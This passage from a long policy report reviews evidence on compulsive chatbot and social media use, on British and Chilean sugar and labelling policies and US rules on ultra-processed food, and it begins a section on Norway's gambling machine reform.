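The posts are also weak evidence about causes. Shen and colleagues propose that chatbots are addictive because people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, and UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes this quality as "fuelling AI addiction". Many users did blame particular features, such as endless customization or constant agreement. But to test whether those features were the cause, researchers would need to compare these users with people who used the same features without trouble. Many posts also mentioned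 loneliness or a habit of excessive daydreaming, and either could have come before the addiction.

Character.AI warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. Like the clingy farewells in companion apps, this warning pressures people who have already decided to leave.

The posts also contain early clues about what helps. Simply trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Hobbies or substitutes such as writing stories helped in 18 of 19 cases among people absorbed in roleplay. Making real friends helped all four people in the companion group who reported trying it, but none of the three in the roleplay group. These numbers are small, and people who recover may be more likely to recommend whatever they tried last. A trial could test whether different kinds of compulsive use need different kinds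 of help.

### The case against calling it addiction

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that researchers have been too quick to speak of "ChatGPT addiction". There are already at least four questionnaires intended to measure it, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such questions can give misleading results when applied to a useful tool. A programmer who relies on ChatGPT all day and gets irritated when it is down might report both preoccupation and withdrawal without having a disorder.

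Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say the label requires convincing evidence of impaired control, negative consequences, psychological distress and difficulty functioning in daily life, which they did not find in existing studies. They also warn that using the label prematurely could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of tools that benefit many people.

Shen and colleagues reply that their Reddit users describe this kind of harm. The posts make it hard to maintain that nobody has a serious problem. But they are unverified and anonymous, and how people describe themselves can depend on the words others offer them. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports an experiment with 824 adults in which researchers suggested to some of them that frequent Instagram use might be an addiction. Most readily accepted the label, many without showing real symptoms. Someone who reads a forum about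 chatbot addiction could be influenced in the same way.

A clinician could ask what happened when a person tried to stop using the chatbot, and find out whether it had caused the trouble at work or had become a way to escape it. None of the trials or surveys included such an assessment. Until researchers do these assessments, "compulsive use" is the better term for someone who keeps reinstalling an app they want to give up.

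## How compulsive use of social media feeds is measured and reduced

Researchers have studied compulsive use of social media feeds for longer than compulsive use of chatbots, and with stronger methods. They have paid people to use feeds less, let them lock themselves out of apps, switched off their accounts for weeks, and asked them about symptoms of addiction. The results differ partly because these methods measure different things. For example, a person can lose control of their use without becoming unhappy, or feel addicted without having the symptoms.

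### Separating habit from self-control

Economists often treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. In habit formation, using something now increases the desire to use it later. People with self-control problems use more than they would have chosen in advance. A habit can be harmless, as when practice makes someone enjoy the piano more, but poor self-control makes it more harmful because each lapse makes the next one more likely.

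In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured habit formation and self-control problems separately in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these six, including 44 minutes in browsers, so the paper's "social media use" includes a good deal of ordinary web browsing.

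To measure habit, researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This lasting difference suggests that their earlier use was partly habitual.

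To measure self-control, researchers gave a random 60% of participants a way to set a daily time limit for each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then immediately get extra time for that day, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not get any.

Without being paid to do so, 89% of participants in the study set limits that would have restricted their earlier use. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such limits. In the last three weeks of the study, 78% still had them. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

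### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is almost twice the reduction they measured, because they used a model to add the long-run effect of weaker habits:

1. In the first three weeks with limits, use fell by 24.3 minutes a day. The model treats this as the whole immediate effect of temptation.
2. The gradual fading of the payment's effect shows how strongly habits carry over. An extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and less in each later period. These amounts add up to about 0.49.
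3. Removing temptation therefore cuts use by 24.3 minutes directly. Weaker habits then cut another 0.49 minutes for each of those minutes, and the new reduction weakens habits further. The total is 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.
4. Those 48 minutes are 31% of the original 153.

About half of the estimate is therefore an extrapolation, and the experiment offers some evidence against it. The model predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. Other assumptions make the estimate conservative. For example, the model assumes that the limits removed all of the temptation, although many people extended theirs.

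The amount of overuse also varies widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the average cost to a user at only $4.62 over three weeks, and note that people can overuse a product and still get a lot of value from it.

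### Switching accounts off

Time limits show whether people use an app more than they want to. Researchers can test whether the app makes people unhappy by having them stop using it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, run with Meta before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison measures the effect of five more weeks without the platform.

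| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value for that improvement | < 0.001 | 0.016 |
| The same, adjusted for the study's many outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Reduction in time on the platform (minutes a day) | 37 | 20 |
| Reduction in time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | 9 | No significant change |

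Emotional state combines answers to three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The improvements are small, roughly equal to 4 in every 100 people changing their answer about happiness from "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had 15%.

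Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).

People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and can't show what would happen if people spent that time offline. The experiments also don't measure compulsive use. Heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones, which is another reason to doubt that hours alone identify the people being harmed. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded anyone who would not leave for $25 a week, probably including some of the most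 compulsive users.

### Apps that users wish nobody had

People may also use an app because everyone around them does. To test this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then along with others at their university. They used real money to encourage honest answers. The table uses the average values from a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

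| Who gives up the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when other participants are also asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university (answers from users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants at the university (answers from users and nonusers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

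The third row suggests that much of the $55 reflects users' wish to avoid being left out. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. A platform that looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that its users gain a lot from the app.

The results for TikTok are less consistent than those for Instagram. In the part of the study that used real money, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some students might welcome a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, which is not a social app, so the answers do not simply reflect a dislike of phones.

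People can feel stuck on a platform because their friends use it, even when their own use isn't compulsive. A student can open Instagram for exactly the 20 minutes they planned and still wish that nobody had it. Limiting only their own time would make matters worse, because their friends would still be there. For smartphones, a group of American parents has tried a collective pledge called Wait Until 8th. Families promise not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed.

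### Symptoms and self-description

Clinical researchers mostly measure compulsive use with questionnaires. The Bergen scale, written for Facebook and later adapted to other platforms, has one question for each of six symptoms: preoccupation, needing more over time, using the app to change one's mood, failed attempts to cut down, distress when unable to use it, and conflict with other parts of life. According to *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, each answer scores from 1 to 5, and a total of 24 or more out of 30 counts as addictive use.

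As with the gambling index, the total can mislead. Someone who answers 4 to every question scores 24, which is above the cut-off. Someone who answers 5 on failed attempts to cut down, distress and conflict but 2 on everything else scores 21, which is below it, despite better fitting the definition of compulsive use. Preoccupation and mood change can also describe an enthusiast. The cut-off cannot be checked against a clinical diagnosis because experts have not agreed on diagnostic criteria for digital addiction, as Sinders and Gad el Rab (2026) point out in *Exploratory study of Addicting Design*.

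Symptom scores give much lower estimates of addiction than people's own descriptions do. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users for a 2025 paper. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2%, or about eight people, had symptoms that put them at risk. The gap was larger for TikTok, at 59% and 9%, according to To Vima.

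Anderson and Wood blame the news media for part of the difference. Over three years they found 4,383 US news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In their experiment with 824 Instagram users, mentioned earlier, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves and the platform more. The label itself may therefore do some harm.

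The 2% figure is consistent with the finding of widespread self-control problems, because many people could exceed their intended use by half an hour a day without coming near a score of 24. The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one of the more severe symptoms of smartphone addiction, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down. A study that requires one symptom will find many times more "addicts" than one that requires nearly all of them.

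### Addictive patterns and screen time

Questionnaires pick up signs of addictive use that a count of hours can miss. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, followed 4,285 American children for four years from about the age of 10. Addictive use of social media rose in 31.3% of them, and addictive use of mobile phones in 24.6%. Signs of addictive use included feeling unable to stop, becoming distressed without the device or using it to escape from problems, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*.

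By the fourth year, nearly 18% of the children reported having had suicidal thoughts and 5% reported suicidal behavior, which includes making plans. In WBHM's *Screen addiction and suicidal behaviors are linked for teens, a study shows*, Xiao says that the groups with high or rising addictive use had two to three times the risk of suicidal behavior. Total screen time at age 10 was not associated with the risk.

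That comparison puts screen time at a disadvantage. The researchers tracked addictive use over four years, up to when they measured suicidal behavior, but they used screen time from the start of the study, when most of the children had barely begun to use social media. Screen time at 14 might have been a better predictor. Distress could also lead to addictive use, since a distressed teenager has more problems to escape from, and the questionnaire includes a question about escape.

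Some of the difference between children also predates their screen use. In *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use*, Grund and Luciana (2025) studied 4,754 children from the same national project. Those who scored higher at age 9 or 10 on urgency, a form of impulsivity, later spent more time on screens at 12 to 15. Xiao's result is still a good reason to ask teenagers whether they can stop, not just how long they spend.

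### What engagement data leaves out

Platforms have far more data than any survey, so it would be convenient if compulsive use showed up in their logs. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to find it there, using viewing records from two short-video datasets. For each video they estimated the viewer's preference, p, from the predicted chance of a click and the share of the video watched. They then fitted this equation:

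p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C measures the time spent on the current video, and T is a running total of earlier watching in the same session, with older videos counting for less. The first two terms describe a benefit that levels off. The researchers call w the intensity of addiction. If w is positive, earlier watching strengthens the response to the current video. It was positive in both datasets.

A positive w is weak evidence of addiction. The same pattern would appear if recommendations matched a person's mood better after a few videos, or if people with a free evening watched more and skipped less. The equation also measures the viewer's benefit by clicks and watching, so it can't detect when someone keeps watching but wishes they would stop.

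In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users to rate the posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62% of those chosen by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%.

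Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts, and they said the hostile political posts made them feel worse about the other side. Engagement therefore had some value as a signal, but it did worst on posts that made people angry. 404 Media (2026) describes a newer study of the same platform, now called X, which also found that the feed prioritized engagement and learned to show people things they hate.

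Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to want posts from their own side. The experiment measured opinions of single posts, so it can't show whether people would have closed the app sooner with a different ranking.

### Which remedies reduce use

Researchers have tested remedies ranging from payments to reminders. The table gives the results for those with measured effects on use.

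| Remedy | Change in use | Period observed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to cut down | 56 minutes a day less while paid, 12 minutes less in weeks 4–6 afterwards | 9 weeks |
| Limits that people chose, with the app closing | 22 minutes a day less | 12 weeks |
| Short pause before an app opens | People gave up 36% of attempts to open it | 6 weeks |
| Grayscale screen | 20 to 38 minutes a day less | About a week |
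| TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers | About 1.5 minutes a day less | Not reported |

An app called one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they open apps they have chosen to use less, then asks whether they still want to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 of its users. Users gave up about a third of their attempts to open the chosen apps, and they tried to open them 37% less often in the sixth week than in the first. But they had all installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no control group. In a separate experiment, the button for backing out had a larger effect than the wait.

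Turning the screen gray makes a feed less attractive without blocking anything. Holte and Ferraro (2020) found that college students who did so used their phones about 38 minutes a day less, and Dekker and Baumgartner (2023) found a reduction of about 20 minutes. Both tests were too short to show whether people get used to a gray screen or switch the color back on, which takes seconds.

TikTok tested a prompt that appears after teenagers have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. According to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, which NPR reported in October 2024, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a 1.4% reduction. The limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment reduced use by 16%. TikTok chose the 60-minute threshold and let teenagers continue past it, whereas the adults in the experiment chose their own limits and most could not override them immediately. The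 adults had also volunteered for a study, and its surveys had guided them through setting the limits, so the difference is not all due to the design of the tool.

Few people seek out such tools. Only about 5% of participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were already using an app to limit their phone use, and users can immediately override the limits built into most phones. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms to prompt people to set limits, or to turn limits on by default. TikTok's result suggests that a default is not enough if users can easily dismiss it.

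Limits that people choose for themselves have the best evidence of a lasting effect, although 12 weeks is a short time to test a habit that may have taken years to form. The payment's effect outlasted the payment, but about four-fifths of it was gone within six weeks. About 12 of the 22 minutes cut by the limits moved to other phone apps, for which people had been less likely to set limits. The researchers detected no such shift with the payment, and they do not know why.

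A platform could also change the feed rather than intervene with the user. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one with the newest posts first, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The test focused on hostility, so it doesn't show whether a less hostile feed is easier to stop using. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, more varied recommendations reduced the pattern they call addiction, but nobody has confirmed this with real viewers.

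### Applying the measures to generated media

Researchers could now repeat the *Digital Addiction* experiment on chatbot use, again with payments and limits. They would need a few thousand volunteers and a phone app that records time in each program and closes it on request, but not the chatbot company's help. Generated video is harder to study because most people see it in feeds that also carry human-made work. The experiment's tracking app recorded that someone was on YouTube but not what they watched. To study generated video separately, researchers would need a record of each item viewed and a reliable label for whether AI made it.

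Questionnaires are even easier to adapt. Researchers turned the Facebook scale into an Instagram scale by replacing one word, and could do the same for any chatbot. The new scale would have the same problems as the original, which critics have already complained about in existing ChatGPT addiction scales. An app could ask a more direct question at the start of an evening, when the person plans to stop, and compare the answer with the time they actually left.

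The Twitter audit would be much harder to repeat for generated media. Pandey and Milli explain that the team needed no cooperation from the platform. Posts left out of the ranked feed still existed, so the researchers could show them to users for comparison. When a company tunes a generator for engagement, the reply or video the untuned model would have made usually doesn't exist. The company would have to save the candidates rejected in best-of-N selection, or let researchers run the model from before the engagement training. Without that access, outsiders could only build an imitation by tuning an open model themselves.

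It is less clear whether generated media will create the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found. People who leave a private chatbot don't miss a friend's party as a result, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that AI content could make a platform's value depend less on how many other people use it. Researchers could ask the same questions about a chatbot, comparing answers about one user leaving with answers about a whole campus leaving.

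Companies could measure compulsive use faster than outsiders. Meta already randomly assigns users of its AI characters to different versions and compares how much each group uses them over a week. If it kept users on their assigned versions for three months and asked a sample from each group how long they had meant to stay, it could find out which version people use more than they want to.

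## Food labels, sugar levies and reformulation

Time limits and reminders help users resist a product without changing it. Governments can instead regulate everyone who sells it, and researchers have evaluated several such policies for food. Chile introduced warning labels in 2016, and Britain started taxing sugary drinks in 2018. Britain also asked food companies to cut sugar voluntarily. All three policies target nutrients, whereas newer American rules and lawsuits target processing itself.

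### Chile's warning labels

Chile's law covers packaged food and drink with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. If a product exceeds a limit for one of these nutrients or for calories, the manufacturer must print a black octagon on the front with words such as "high in sugar". A package can carry up to four labels. Companies may not sell or promote labeled products in schools or market them to children under 14. *Front-of-Pack Labeling in Chile* lists cartoon characters, free toys, contests and games among the banned methods. In 2018 Chile banned all television advertising of labeled products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

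The government tightened the limits in three steps, which gave companies time to change their recipes. The table shows the limits for solid food and the share of best-selling solid products that exceeded the final limits.

| Per 100 g | 2016 limit | 2018 limit | 2019 limit | Over the 2019 limit before the law | Over it in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories (kcal) | 350 | 300 | 275 | 46.1% | 46.6% |
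| Sugar (g) | 22.5 | 15 | 10 | 34.3% | 29.9% |
| Saturated fat (g) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 38.1% | 33.1% |
| Sodium (mg) | 800 | 500 | 400 | 41.9% | 28.6% |

The shares come from Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), who photographed products in Santiago supermarkets for *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*. When drinks are included, the share of best-sellers over at least one limit fell from 70.8% to 52.5%. Drinks and other liquids changed most, with the share over the sugar limit falling from 33.4% to 11.7%. Many breakfast cereals also dropped below the sugar limit, but candies hardly changed, probably because cutting their sugar below 10% would make them a different product.

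The share of solid foods over the calorie limit did not fall. A manufacturer can replace some of the sugar in a cookie with starch and leave the calories almost unchanged. This is a serious gap because, in the feeding trials, energy density had the largest effect on how much people ate.

In *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024) compared what 2,844 urban households bought in the year after the 2018 tightening with a projection of the trend before the law. Households bought 36.8% less sugar from products over the final limits. They bought more of other products, so their total sugar purchases fell by only 20.2%. The total calories they bought fell by 8.3%, or 36 kcal per person per day.

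Nearly all of the drop in sugar came from drinks. Calories from drinks fell by 24.5%, compared with 3.8% for food. Calories from foods that exceeded two or more limits fell by 20.3%, while calories from foods that exceeded exactly one limit rose by 11.8%. Some shoppers may have chosen foods with fewer labels, and some manufacturers may have changed a recipe just enough to lose one label.

The labels, advertising limits and school ban started together, so the study of purchases can't show how much each contributed. It also had no comparison country, and some of its results changed when the researchers used a shorter period before the law as the baseline. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure* reports that exposure to ads for these products fell by 44% among preschoolers and 58% among adolescents.

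### Britain's soft drinks levy

Britain announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and started charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a liter on drinks with at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 g, and nothing on drinks with less than 5 g. Pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and small producers were exempt.

Under these tiers, a new recipe lowered the levy only if it took the drink below a threshold. The maker of a cola with 10.6 g of sugar per 100 ml would have paid 24p a liter. Cutting the sugar to 8.1 g would have saved nothing, cutting it to 7.9 g would have saved 6p, and cutting it to 4.9 g would have saved the full 24p. A company selling 10 million liters a year would have saved £2.4 million annually with the last change.

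Companies had two years to make the change, and many waited until near the end. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites. Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks eligible for the levy had more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml. That share hardly moved at first. Fifty days before the levy started, it was 19.5 percentage points below its earlier trend, and 50 days after, it was 30.7 points below. By February 2019 the share was 15.4%. Exempt juices and milk drinks changed much less, which is good evidence that the levy caused most of the change.

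The average sugar content of these drinks fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020, from 3.8 g to 2.1 g per 100 ml, according to *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025), by Britain's tax authority and finance ministry. Companies also sold 21.3% more liters, so total sugar fell less. The trade magazine The Grocer puts that drop at 34.3%, from 135,391 to 89,019 tonnes.

These figures overstate the levy's effect because people were already buying fewer sugary drinks before the announcement. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023), which replaced a retracted paper that contained a weighting error, corrected for this trend. A year after the levy started, households were buying only 8 g (2.7%) less sugar a week in soft drinks, including milk and juice, than the earlier trend predicted. In a household of 2.4 people, that is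 about 2 kcal per person per day.

In *Soft Drinks Bottling Line* (2026), the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, cites a later estimate about nine times as large, a reduction of 18 kcal per person per day. The two estimates use different data and comparisons. Rogers and colleagues assume that the decline of 2014–2016 would have continued, so their figure is too low if the decline would have slowed without the levy. The levy's effect on recipes is much better established than its effect on how much sugar people bought.

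The IFS attributes nearly 80% of the 18 kcal reduction to reformulation, so most of the benefit did not depend on shoppers reading labels, noticing prices or resisting temptation. They could keep buying the same brand and get less sugar.

### The voluntary program

In 2016 Britain also asked food companies to cut the sugar in ten categories, such as cookies, cereals and chocolate, by 20% by 2020. The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), the program's final report, found that sugar fell by 3.5% in food from shops and by 0.2% since 2017 in food from restaurants, cafes and takeaways.

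| Product | Policy | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks | Levy | −46% |
| Packaged milk-based drinks | Voluntary, with a threat of the levy | −29.7% (from 2017) |
| Breakfast cereals | Voluntary | −14.9% |
| Yogurts | Voluntary | −13.5% |
| Cookies | Voluntary | −3.1% |
| Chocolate | Voluntary | −0.9% |

The total sugar sold in the ten categories rose by 7.1% because people bought more of these foods. The first months of the pandemic, when people ate more at home, explain part of the rise. But sugar sales had already been rising in 2019, as the campaign group Sustain points out in *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed*.

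### Why the levy changed more recipes

Under the levy, a drinks company could compare its product with the 5 g threshold and calculate exactly how much tax a new recipe would save. The voluntary program assessed average sugar across whole categories and imposed no charge on companies that did nothing. Companies that cut sugar also risked losing customers to sweeter rivals. The levy reduced this risk because rivals that kept their sugar had to pay the tax. Chile's law likewise covered nearly all sellers, although it gave small firms three extra years and exempted the very smallest until June 2026.

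Drinks are also easier to reformulate than food. A sweetener can replace the sugar in a cola, but the sugar in a chocolate bar provides much of its bulk and texture. In Chile, where food and drinks came under the same law, drinks changed far more. Part of the gap between 46% and 3.5% therefore comes from the products, not the policies.

However, ease of reformulation was not enough by itself. Scarborough and colleagues cite a voluntary campaign in Austria, where the number of drinks below a target of 7.4 g of sugar per 100 ml rose by only 13% in seven years. Makers of milk-based drinks in Britain paid no levy, but Sustain reports that the government had warned them it would extend the levy to their products if they missed their sugar-reduction target. They cut sugar by more than the target, and by much more than any food category in the program, which suggests that a believable threat of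 a tax can have some of the same effect as a tax.

### Thresholds, sweeteners and health

Many companies cut just enough sugar to avoid the levy. Drinks with 4.5 to 5 g of sugar per 100 ml made up 2% of the liters sold before the levy and 10% afterward, according to the IFS. The companies were optimizing for the threshold, much as a language model in training optimizes for a reward model's scores.

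In January 2028, Britain will lower its sugar levy threshold to 4.5 g per 100 ml and extend the levy to sweetened milk drinks. The IFS expects this to remove only about 0.3 kcal per person per day. A company can cut a drink's sugar from 4.9 g to 4.4 g and avoid the tax while keeping most of the sugar. Because the price doesn't rise, buyers have no new reason to switch to a diet version. The IFS calculates that raising the tax on the most sugary drinks by 7p a liter would reduce average calorie intake by the same amount, with a larger reduction in the households that consume the most sugar.

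Sweeteners replaced some of the sugar. In Rogers and colleagues' data, average household purchases of sugar-free drinks, not counting bottled water, rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 liters a week. The levy sets no limit on sweetness, so a company can remove all the sugar and still adjust the recipe to the bliss point. The levy reduces one ingredient without changing the company's aim of selling a drink that people keep buying.

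The evidence that the levy improved health is weaker than the evidence that it changed recipes. HMRC and HM Treasury cite an estimate that the levy may have prevented up to 5,000 cases of obesity among girls aged 10 and 11. They also report that hospital admissions for tooth extractions due to decay were 28.6% lower among children under 5, and 5.5% lower among those aged 5 to 9, than researchers expected without the levy. Neither result comes from an experiment, and the obesity estimate covers only one group of children.

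An effect on teeth is plausible because sugary drinks directly cause decay. Weight depends on everything a person eats, and even the larger estimate of 18 kcal a day is less than 1% of an adult's usual intake. In the first NIH feeding trial, intake on the two diets differed by 508 kcal a day. Researchers would have trouble detecting the effect of an 18 kcal change on a country's average weight, even if the effect were real.

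### Rules about processing

A cola sweetened with sucralose instead of sugar avoids the British levy and Chile's sugar label, but it would count as ultra-processed under a definition that the US government proposed on December 2, 2026. Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes first U.S. definition of ultraprocessed food* (2026) quotes Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. giving a soft drink with sucralose as an example. He said that plain frozen peas would not count. A company that reformulates to satisfy a sugar rule can therefore end up with a product that a processing rule targets.

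The federal government has proposed its first definition of ultra-processed food, but the definition is not yet final. *Trump administration proposes UPF definition as industry warns of unintended consequences* (Crawford, 2026) describes it as a definition for research, so it would not restrict any product by itself. Officials say they are only "beginning the process", according to *Government still in planning phase for definition of ultra-processed foods* (Beach, 2026).

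On the same day, the government proposed new school meal rules that would ban artificial sweeteners and require protein at breakfast. These rules could have a more direct effect because the national lunch program feeds about 30 million children a day. The School Nutrition Association welcomes healthier meals but worries about the cost. More than a third of school meal programs ended the 2023–24 school year with a deficit.

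California already has a legal definition of ultra-processed food for schools, in Assembly Bill 1264, which the governor signed in October 2025. A food counts as ultra-processed if it contains certain industrial additives, such as emulsifiers or colors, and either is high in sugar, sodium or saturated fat or contains a sweetener such as sucralose. The state health department has until June 2028 to decide which of these foods are "of concern". Schools must start phasing those foods out in 2029 and stop selling them by 2035.

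San Francisco instead went to court in December 2025, suing ten manufacturers of ultra-processed food, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé. The San Francisco City Attorney (2025) alleges that the industry knew its products were making people sick. According to the law blog Daily Intake, the city is relying on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The case stayed in state court after the two sides argued over which court should hear it. In August 2026 a judge refused to make the companies repay what the city had spent on that dispute, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*.

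In an earlier lawsuit, Brian Martinez sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other companies over his type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. A federal court in Pennsylvania permanently dismissed the case in 2026 because he could not show that their products had made him ill (Zimmerman, 2026, *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*). One person's diabetes can have many causes, and most people eat hundreds of products from dozens of companies. San Francisco's case concerns marketing and costs across the city, so it may not have to trace one person's illness to particular snacks, but the city will still need evidence that the companies' conduct caused harm.

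### Is the category too broad to regulate?

The Consumer Brands Association, which represents manufacturers, objects that scientists have not agreed on a definition of "ultra-processed", as the Washington Examiner reports in *San Francisco sues companies over 'ultra-processed' foods*. Critics of the Nova classification add that it ignores nutrition. It can put packaged whole wheat bread and high-fiber cereal in the same group as soda. A tax or ban on the whole group would raise the price of some foods that dietitians recommend, and a warning on most supermarket products would not help people choose.

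Defenders of the ultra-processed category reply that its foods have something in common besides nutrients. FoodPrint's *In new journal issue, researchers warn about "Big Food's tobacco moment"* summarizes an essay by Carlos Monteiro, the Brazilian researcher who originated the concept. He argues that industrial additives matter mainly because of what they let companies do, such as use cheaper ingredients, make food more craveable and extend its shelf life. A study in the same journal issue followed people for decades and found that those who ate more ultra-processed food had higher rates of disease and death, even after adjusting for sugar, saturated fat and sodium, which made little difference. A more nutritious diet reduced some of the risks but did not remove them. These results are a reason to doubt that nutrients explain everything, but like the earlier long-term studies, they can't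 show that processing caused the illness.

Defenders also point out that regulators do not have to treat every product in the category alike. In slides for The Milbank Quarterly's webinar, Gearhardt proposes warning labels, taxes on high-risk products such as sugary drinks, limits on marketing to children, and limits on what shops can stock, especially near schools. This approach is a better answer to the objection about whole wheat bread, because a government can tax soda without deciding whether the bread is ultra-processed. It also makes the broad category less necessary, since Britain taxed soda and Chile labeled it using only nutrient limits.

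A definition based on additives can also miss foods that are high in calories per gram. Hall's second feeding trial suggested that this energy density matters more for overeating than additives do. Potato chips made from potatoes, oil and salt are energy-dense but contain none of the additives on California's list. A test for additives alone would restrict a whole wheat loaf with an emulsifier and allow the chips. California's second test would exempt the loaf if it were low in sugar, sodium and saturated fat, but the law would still not cover the chips.

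## Limits on gambling machines in Norway and Britain

Norway removed its slot machines in 2007, going further than Britain's sugar levy and Chile's warning labels, which left the products on sale. It then introduced a smaller number of machines with tighter controls. The removal is a good test of whether slot machines cause gambling problems or only attract people who already have them. Britain has kept its betting-shop machines and online slots but limits how much people can bet and how fast they can play.

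### How Norway replaced its machines

In 2001, more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norwegian grocery stores, shopping centers and bus stations. As more people sought treatment for gambling problems, the government decided to give Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company, a monopoly on the machines. The private companies sued, and the delay split the reform into steps. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, describe the sequence:

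1. In July 2006, the government banned banknote acceptors. Anyone who wanted to gamble a 500-kroner note first had to change it into at least 25 coins.
2. At the end of June 2007, the old machines disappeared, although similar games remained in bingo halls.
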